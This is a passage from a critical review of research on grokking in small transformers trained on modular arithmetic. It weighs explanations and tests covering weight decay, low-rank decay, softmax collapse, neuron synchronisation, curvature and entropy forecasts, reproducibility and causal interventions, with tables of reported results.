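The last assumption leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is what builds the Fourier circuit. If weight decay only shrank all the weights of a ReLU network in proportion, the highest-scoring answer would not change, and a memorising network would go on memorising. Truong and colleagues' own comparison of optimisers also shows that small weights are not enough. When they used plain stochastic gradient descent with their AdamW settings, the weights shrank almost to zero before the network had fitted even its training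 data.

The formula was tested on transformers trained on half of the addition table. The results table gives averages over seven runs for three of the seven primes.

| P | V_fit | V_after | Measured delay (steps) | Predicted delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 2,086 | 1,679 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 950 | 1,322 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 585 | 1,004 |

Across all 49 runs, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The formula therefore orders the primes well but greatly understates the differences between them. The measured delay is 3.6 times as long at P = 53 as at P = 127, but the predicted ratio is only 1.7.

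Part of the agreement is also built into the comparison. Training stopped soon after each network grokked, so V_after is close to the value at the grokking step. Whenever a quantity shrinks by a constant fraction per step, the time elapsed is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its starting and final values.

The rate γ also needs a correction. Weight decay alone would give a rate of about 0.002, because when each weight shrinks by 0.1%, its square shrinks by about 0.2%. Truong and colleagues instead compare their measured rate of about 0.0014 with a nominal rate of 0.001, the learning rate times the decay coefficient, and conclude that AdamW shrinks the weights about 40% faster than weight decay alone. But the weights shrank more slowly than they would have under weight decay alone, presumably because gradient updates offset part of the decay. The predicted delays in the table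 also match a rate of 0.002.

The delay depended on weight decay much as the formula suggests. Truong and colleagues' figures imply that raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 1 shortened it from about 12,000 steps to about 1,000. By the same formula, reducing the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 should have made grokking about 20 times slower, but the average grokking step rose about 120-fold, from 840 to 100,350. They report that a straight line explains 92% of the variance in this test, but the line predicts negative grokking times for the two largest learning rates.

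They also used the formula to forecast the delay from the first 100 steps after the fitting step. Over 60 runs with the same settings but different random seeds, the forecasts were off by 34.6% on average, and 57 of them were too long. The standard deviation of the delays was only about 19% of their mean, so always guessing the mean delay would probably have been more accurate.

### Too little decay and too much

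*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, by Verma (2026), maps how weight decay strength affects the outcome. The main experiments use a four-layer transformer with layer normalisation, trained on half the pairs for P = 97.

| Decay coefficient | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.016 | Memorises, almost never groks |
| About 0.1 to 2 | Almost always groks, after 1,090 epochs at 0.1 and 83 at 2 |
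| 10 | Collapses, with identical attention patterns in all heads |

The lower boundary comes from 210 runs and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.020. It depends on how long the networks trained, so weight decay below it may still have an effect. If weaker decay only slows the clean-up, longer training would lower the boundary.

The upper limit on weight decay varies between networks. With a coefficient of 2, Verma's transformers grokked quickly, but only three of the ten that Truong and colleagues trained grokked, each after more than 40,000 steps. Stronger decay therefore speeds up the clean-up only while the network can still fit its training data.

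In Verma's main run, the average similarity between the heads' attention patterns rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time the network grokked, then fell to 0.88 while accuracy stayed high. The patterns grew apart after generalisation, much as the heads did in the list-sorting networks. But Verma compared only the patterns, not the heads' outputs, so the heads may not have taken on different functions.

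Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs at coefficients between 0.1 and 2, and four of them lost their high accuracy after grokking. Verma limits all these claims to modular arithmetic in small models and does not claim that generalisation requires weight decay.

### Decay aimed at the rank

Many modern transformers normalise their queries and keys, so multiplying a query matrix by a constant leaves the attention pattern unchanged. Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, points out that ordinary weight decay only rescales the matrix in this way, so it cannot directly simplify what the matrix computes.

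Li's alternative, low-rank decay, subtracts the same amount from every singular value. If a matrix has singular values of 3, 1 and 0.1, ordinary weight decay of 10% shrinks them to 2.7, 0.9 and 0.09, keeping their proportions the same. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 2.9, 0.9 and 0, which removes the weakest direction.

Li compared low-rank decay with ordinary weight decay in a two-layer transformer with normalised queries and keys, trained on addition mod 97. When trained on 40% of the pairs, the network with low-rank decay passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while the one with ordinary decay stayed below 50%. Li also measured the stable rank of the query and key matrices. A matrix's stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. It fell from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps under low-rank decay, but stayed at about 25 under ordinary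 decay.

In this run, the weights became low-rank well before the model generalised, whereas in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers rank fell most steeply after generalisation. So the order depends partly on how training penalises the weights.

The comparison has weaknesses. The strongest ordinary decay Li tried was 0.05, below the range in which Verma's networks grokked almost every time. The cause of the rapid fall in rank is also unclear. Li does not give the learning rate, but at the common value of 0.001, the strongest low-rank decay tested would remove only about 2.5% of a typical singular value in 500 steps.

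Li calls the work a preliminary draft and notes that nearly all the evidence comes from modular addition, that there are no confidence intervals over several seeds, and that some runs were unstable. Li also says the experiments do not show that the fall in rank causes generalisation. Ordinary decay may still help such a network indirectly, because it shrinks the weight matrices, and a gradient update of the same size then changes their direction more.

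### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues trained a network on division for a million steps without weight decay, and it eventually generalised. Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly, and that the speed of the transition depends on the two effects combined. This would explain why grokking is possible but slow without weight decay, although they did not test the idea.

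Three other explanations do not require weight decay. One is a delayed move from lazy learning to feature learning, which Kumar and colleagues demonstrated in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. Their two-layer network learned a polynomial by gradient descent without weight decay. The delay depended on how well the initial features suited the task and on how fast the features could change, which the researchers controlled by rescaling the network's output. This explanation does not require the weight norm to fall, which fits what He and colleagues observed.

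Lyu and colleagues (2024) combined this idea with weight decay. They proved that networks with large initial weights and a small amount of decay can stay near the lazy solution for a long time, then move sharply to one with small weights. In their account, the large initial weights cause the plateau and weight decay ends it, so both mechanisms can operate in the same run.

Thilak and colleagues (2022) attribute grokking without regularisation to slingshots, episodes late in training when an adaptive optimiser such as Adam becomes unstable and the last layer's weights grow abruptly. In their experiments without weight decay, networks grokked almost only when a slingshot began. But slingshots are not always necessary. Most of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained with weight decay grokked without slingshots, and Kumar and colleagues' network grokked without an adaptive optimiser.

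The fourth account concerns rounding errors. After the fitting step, a network can lower its loss just by scaling up its logits, which leaves its answers unchanged. Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that this scaling delays generalisation and eventually halts learning.

The softmax converts logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. If these terms are scaled so that the right answer's is 1, a wrong answer whose logit is lower by m adds e^(−m) to the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about 0.00000006 to 1 leaves it at 1, so a wrong answer's term is lost when m exceeds about 16.6. Once this is true of every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero and the right answer's logit receives no gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. When they replaced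 the softmax with a function that avoids it, networks grokked without weight decay.

The four explanations therefore lead to different expectations for a run without weight decay.

| Explanation | Expected without weight decay | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | No grokking unless something else favours efficient circuits | None for Nanda and colleagues without some other regularisation; very late for Power and colleagues |
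| Lazy to rich training | Grokking if useful features develop slowly | Grokking on a polynomial task (Kumar and colleagues) |
| Slingshots | Grokking when a slingshot begins | Almost always the case (Thilak and colleagues) |
| Softmax collapse | No further learning once rounding removes the gradient | Grokking after a change to the softmax (Prieto and colleagues) |

Networks trained on squared error have no softmax and cannot keep lowering their loss by scaling up their logits. Without weight decay, such networks grokked modular addition in Mehendale and Chopra's experiments but not in Xu's three control runs. Softmax collapse cannot explain those failures, so at least one other obstacle can keep a network on the plateau.

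It is also unclear whether a network that groks without weight decay goes through a clean-up phase. Measuring the excluded loss in such a run would show whether the network still loses its memorised answers when training doesn't penalise keeping them. Nanda and colleagues measured the excluded loss in a run without weight decay, but that network never generalised, so the question remains open.

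## Whether early structure predicts or causes generalisation

The weakest claim about an early structure is that it appears before the network groks. A stronger claim is that when it appears predicts when the network groks, and the strongest is that it causes the network to generalise.

To show that a structure appears before grokking, researchers have to record when it appears in many runs and check that the same measure stays low in untrained networks and in runs that never grok. To show that it predicts grokking, they have to find that runs with the same settings grok earlier when the structure develops earlier, and that its timing predicts the grokking step more accurately than a simple guess such as the average. To show that it causes generalisation, they have to change the structure and little else, see an effect on generalisation, and check that an equally large change to something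 else doesn't have that effect.

Fitting the training data always comes before grokking, but when a run fits may not predict when it groks. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026), every run on a given task fitted its training data at the same checkpoint, but the runs grokked at different steps, so the fitting step could not predict which runs would grok early.

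### Synchronised neurons

Sivasankar measured how far a network's hidden neurons agree on one frequency. The method averages each neuron's activation over all inputs with the same answer, then finds the strongest frequency in the resulting list. The score is

synchronisation = (s − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R)

where s is the share of neurons at the most popular frequency and R is the number of frequencies. The score is 1 if all the neurons agree and 0 if they are spread evenly. A run counts as synchronised once the score reaches 0.5, which takes about half the neurons when there are many frequencies. A network can generalise perfectly without getting there. If the neurons of a network like that of Nanda and colleagues were divided evenly among five of 56 frequencies, it would score only 0.19.

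The first version of the paper, from June 2026, described synchronisation on modular addition as a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the Fourier circuit. Sivasankar withdraws both claims in the revised version. The causal claim rested on an experiment that changed weight decay after the neurons had synchronised, but never changed the synchronisation itself. The significance test was also faulty, because every shuffle of the labels gave the same score up to rounding error, so the test could not show how much the score varies by chance. The revision instead compares the score with those of 200 untrained networks per task.

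Sivasankar also dropped the analyses of modular addition and ran new experiments on multiplication modulo three primes and on six finite groups. Two of these groups amount to addition mod 20 and mod 72 with relabelled symbols. Sivasankar trained a two-layer transformer 20 times on each of the nine tasks, and 179 of the 180 runs reached 95% test accuracy, the threshold for grokking.

Synchronisation predicted the timing of grokking poorly. Across 178 runs, the rank correlation between the synchronisation step and the grokking step within each task was 0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the two events varied more than the grokking step. For multiplication mod 113, the standard deviation was 1,124 steps for the gap and 289 for the grokking step. Adding the average gap to the synchronisation step would have been a less accurate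 way to predict grokking than always guessing the average grokking step.

Sivasankar measured only the first layer's hidden neurons, which may not matter much. In one earlier run on modular addition, removing them lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88.

### Reading the task in its own order

The main result that still holds concerns when structure becomes visible. For multiplication modulo a prime, waves should appear when the answers are listed in order of exponent. Sivasankar computed the score from the same neuron averages with the answers in this order, in numerical order and in random orders. The table shows how often synchronisation came before grokking, among the runs in which the score reached the threshold and stayed there for 500 steps. A negative lead means synchronisation came after grokking on average.

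| Prime | Exponent order | Mean lead (steps) | Numerical order | Mean lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 19 of 20 | 1,960 | 1 of 18 | −2,311 |
| 97 | 17 of 19 | 1,237 | 1 of 11 | −1,327 |
| 113 | 13 of 20 | 405 | 0 of 18 | −2,306 |

Both orders use the same activations. The structure is usually present before the network generalises, but in numerical order it would seem to form well afterwards. A change that appears late can therefore be an artefact of looking for the wrong waves.

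The score reached the threshold first in exponent order in 59 of the 60 networks, but it also had less far to rise in that order. At P = 97, 95% of untrained networks scored below 0.24 in exponent order and below 0.05 in numerical order. When Sivasankar required the same rise above each order's untrained level, exponent order still came first in at least 16 of 20 runs at every prime.

On permutations of five objects, where the measure counts representations instead of frequencies, 10 of the 20 networks synchronised before fitting their training data at step 900. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that some structure forms during memorisation. The evidence is weaker than for multiplication because there are only five representations, so neurons can match more easily by chance. Two networks were above the threshold before training began.

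Whether synchronisation comes before grokking can also depend on how its onset is defined. On the group equivalent to addition mod 72, synchronisation came first in 17 of 20 runs when the score only had to reach the threshold, but in 10 of 20 when it had to stay there for 500 steps.

### Forecasts from curvature and entropy

Xu proposed the curvature of the loss as an early sign of grokking. The measure compares the weights reached by updating on batch A and then batch B with those reached from the same starting weights in the reverse order. If the gradients do not change with the weights, both orders end at the same point. The distance between the end points, scaled by the size of the updates, indicates how curved the loss is.

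In all 12 grokking runs, this measure rose to more than ten times its early level 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. But it also rose 30- to 50-fold on two operations that the networks never learned, so a tenfold threshold would have wrongly predicted grokking there. The total rise did separate the two groups, since it was at least 513-fold in every run that grokked. However, Xu notes that the curves overlap early in training, so the difference becomes clear only in retrospect.

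Xu also found that the lead grows as a power of the grokking step, with an exponent of 1.27, and that this relation explains 97% of the variance across 43 runs at different learning rates. The relation cannot forecast grokking because the lead is the grokking step minus the step at which curvature starts to rise, so calculating it requires knowing the grokking step. The lead and the grokking step are also bound to grow together if curvature starts to rise early. At the lowest learning rate, the rise began within the first 5% of training, which makes the lead about 95% of the grokking step.

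The formula that Truong and colleagues derived from the entropy of activations can at least be used while a network is training:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts about 4,700 more steps before grokking. It explains 54% of the variance in remaining time. Its 95% prediction interval is about ±6,000 steps, which is wide given that grokking happens at step 14,360 on average. Entropy predicted remaining time better than the six alternatives tested, including the weight norm and the speed at which entropy falls. The alternatives did not include the number of steps already trained. This omission is important because the remaining time shrinks with every step, so any quantity that falls steadily during a run will track it to some extent.

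Truong and colleagues also tested the formula on runs left out of the fit. At the last checkpoint before grokking, its estimate of the grokking step was off by 3.2% on average. The task is trivial by then, because with a checkpoint every 200 steps, predicting that the network will grok immediately would be off by about 1.4% in an average run. They also report about 12,000 steps of advance warning, measured from when the error first falls below 20%. But the error can't be calculated until the network has grokked, and a forecast can be briefly accurate and then become wrong.

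### How repeatable the outcome is

Forecasts and experiments are harder to evaluate if small chance differences determine whether a network generalises. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) studied this in a transformer with 11,856 weights, small enough to train hundreds of times. The tasks use moduli of 10 or less, and a run counts as successful if its best test accuracy reaches 70%.

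Success on addition mod 10, with 80% of the pairs used for training, depended strongly on weight decay:

| Weight decay | Success at 70% accuracy | Success at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 70% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The amount of training data mattered too. On a harder task, (ab + cd) mod 10, none of the ten networks trained on about 8% of the possible inputs succeeded, but all five networks trained on 40% did.

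These rates measure generalisation more than grokking, because test accuracy rose only slightly later than training accuracy. The 70% threshold is also low for addition mod 10. About 73% of the test pairs should have their mirror image in the training set, so a network could often pass by memorising.

Ootani then changed only the rounding errors, by running the calculation on four processor threads instead of one. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which slightly alters the rounding. With the same data and initial weights, 49 of 300 runs had a different outcome. The number of successful runs rose only from 74 to 81, because 28 runs went from failure to success and 21 from success to failure. Switching from a processor to a graphics card changed 19 of 100 outcomes, again with almost no effect on the number of successes.

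The data and initial weights therefore did not determine the outcome of about one run in six. Forecasting such runs requires information from training itself. Comparing one altered run with one unaltered run is also unreliable, even if both have the same seed. In Ootani's early runs, the graphics card appeared to cut the success rate from 95% to 45%, but the effect vanished when Ootani compared the devices seed by seed.

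Larger networks seem to grok more reliably. All but one of Sivasankar's runs grokked. The timing still varies, though. Five transformers that Truong and colleagues trained with identical settings grokked between steps 9,200 and 26,500, so an experiment on timing needs many runs.

Ootani also found that the strength of Fourier features in the embeddings was almost unrelated to test accuracy. A network this small can apparently generalise without the circular arrangement of numbers that larger networks often form. Networks with better accuracy had more wave-like outputs, but this is partly true by definition, since a correct addition table is periodic.

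### Restricting the gradient

To test for a causal role, Xu first recorded how the attention weights moved during ordinary training and found the 16 main directions of that movement, which I will call here simply the learned subspace. In new runs, from step 500 onwards, Xu split each gradient into the part inside this subspace and the part outside it, and weakened the outside part:

new gradient = inside part + (1 − s) × outside part

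For comparison, other runs used random subspaces of the same size.

| Strength s | Learned subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Grokking delayed, by 600 to 800 steps at 0.75 | Shift of less than 50 steps |
| 1 | No grokking in 12 runs | No grokking |

The full-strength result does not show whether the learned directions differ from any others, because the network has about 290,000 weights and any 16 directions are too few. Only the results at partial strength depend on the choice of subspace.

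Xu's experiment leaves the gradient along the learned directions intact and weakens it along all other directions. The resulting delay in grokking shows, if anything, that grokking also requires those other directions. The experiment does not test Xu's conclusion that grokking requires access to the learned directions, because it never restricts that access.

The random control is weak because AdamW, the optimiser Xu uses, normalises the size of gradients and so cancels a uniform reduction. A random 16-dimensional subspace contains less than 1% of the length of a typical gradient in this network, so at s = 0.75 almost the whole gradient shrinks to a quarter of its size. AdamW cancels this, which leaves the random condition close to ordinary training, so it should have little effect. With the learned subspace, 16 directions become four times as strong relative to the rest, and AdamW does not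 cancel that. A fairer control would favour other directions that carry as much of the gradient as the learned ones.

Xu's second experiment tested whether curvature triggers grokking. From step 500, Xu repeatedly pushed the weights along the directions in which the two update orders disagree. The pushes were 50 to 500 times as long as a gradient step. Control runs received equally large pushes in random directions. All 27 runs grokked at around step 3,200, with no detectable difference from ordinary training. This result does not support the idea that rising curvature causes grokking, although pushing weights along these directions is not quite the same as making the loss more curved.

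### Mixing activations

Truong and colleagues tried to change the entropy of the activations directly. During training, they took the vector from which the network computes its logits and mixed 90% of it with 10% of another example's vector. They trained the network to give the right answer from both the original and the mixed vector.

| Condition | Runs that grokked | Average grokking step |
|---|---|---|
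| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing, with the weight norm held to its ordinary course | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

They conclude that falling entropy, not the weight norm, is the main driver of generalisation. The evidence that mixing alone causes a delay is modest (p = 0.044, one-sided), while the evidence for a delay in the third condition is much stronger (p = 0.00005). It is harder to establish whether entropy is responsible for these delays.

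Blending two unrelated examples multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each direction keeps the same share of the variance, so the entropy does not change. Any effect of blending on entropy must therefore come from how the network adapts to it.

That adaptation could slow grokking for other reasons. If the right answer's logit leads all others by 10 before blending, it leads most of them by 9 afterwards, and the other example's answer by only 8. This nearly triples the loss, so the gradient pushes harder for large logits, against weight decay. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out side effects on the gradients and the optimiser, and they call their evidence interventional rather than causal.

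Rescaling the weights during training to control for weight norm lengthened the delay by about another 3,000 steps, which suggests that rescaling itself affects the delay. Runs with rescaling but no mixing would show how large this effect is.

Truong and colleagues report that mixing kept the entropy of ten networks from falling below 0.609, yet all ten grokked. This result also does not fit the claim that entropy must fall below a critical value before a network can grok.

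### A training set that prevents grokking

An indicator of grokking should be absent, or at least clearly different, in runs that do not grok. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, created such runs by changing only how they divided the data. (The lead author is not the Tian whose three-stage theory appeared earlier.) They trained a two-layer transformer on half the pairs for addition mod 97, but always put (a, b) and (b, a) in the same set, either training or test. Test accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. Grokking gradually returned as they lowered the share of these mirrored pairs kept together towards 70%.

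Three proposed indicators of grokking were present in these runs. The training loss still had the spikes known as slingshots, some frequencies still stood out in the neuron-logit map, and the training set was as large as usual. None of the three therefore guarantees grokking. The Fourier evidence is less clear than the other two, because the frequencies stood out much less than in a network that had grokked. They could belong to a circuit that had started to form but needed longer training.

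The new split gives the network less to learn from. If a + b and b + a count as one sum, a random half of the table includes about 75% of the distinct sums, whereas a half that keeps such pairs together includes only 50%. This may not be the full explanation, because Truong and colleagues' transformers grokked with a random 20% of the table, which covers just 36% of the distinct sums. The outcome probably also depends on the architecture, the weight decay or the length of training.

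Tian and colleagues explain grokking in terms of two low-loss regions, the set of weight settings that give low training loss and the set that give low test loss. On this account, grokking requires the regions to overlap only partly, so that a network can enter the training region first and reach the overlap later. If the regions coincide, a network that fits the training data also generalises, so there can be no delay.

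The experiment shows that the choice of training pairs can decide whether a network groks, but it does not show that misaligned regions are the cause. The researchers did not measure the regions' volumes, which they consider infeasible. They say the new split prevents grokking because it carries too little information, which is different from aligning the regions.

They tested alignment separately by training on x^y mod 1997 with increasingly large ranges of x and y. As the data grew, memorisation gave way to immediate generalisation, as the theory predicts. But no setting in this sweep produced grokking, so the results cannot show that alignment makes grokking disappear.

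### Which claims the evidence supports

| Study and structure | Comes first? | Forecasts the grokking step? | Causes generalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, Fourier circuit | Yes, in five runs | Not tested | Partly supported |
| Sivasankar, synchronised neurons | Usually, in the task's own order | Barely | Claim withdrawn |
| Xu, curvature | Yes, but also rises without grokking | Not shown | No effect in 27 runs |
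| Xu, learned subspace | Not the question tested | Not tested | Unclear, because the control is weak |
| Truong and colleagues, entropy | Yes, in ten runs | Roughly | Unclear, because mixing has other effects |
| Ootani, Fourier features in embeddings | Not tested | Not tested | Apparently not required in a very small network |
| Tian and colleagues, low-loss regions | Not tested | Not tested | The data split matters, but misalignment is unproven |

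The best causal evidence comes from Nanda and colleagues, who made partly trained networks more accurate by keeping only the key frequencies in their logits. This supports a causal role for the circuit in generalisation, but it does not show that a network would grok sooner if the circuit formed sooner.

A direct test would remove the key frequencies from the weights partway through the plateau, let training continue, and measure how much this delays grokking. Control runs would remove equally large components at other frequencies. If early structure determines the timing, removing the key frequencies should cause a much longer delay than in the controls. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.
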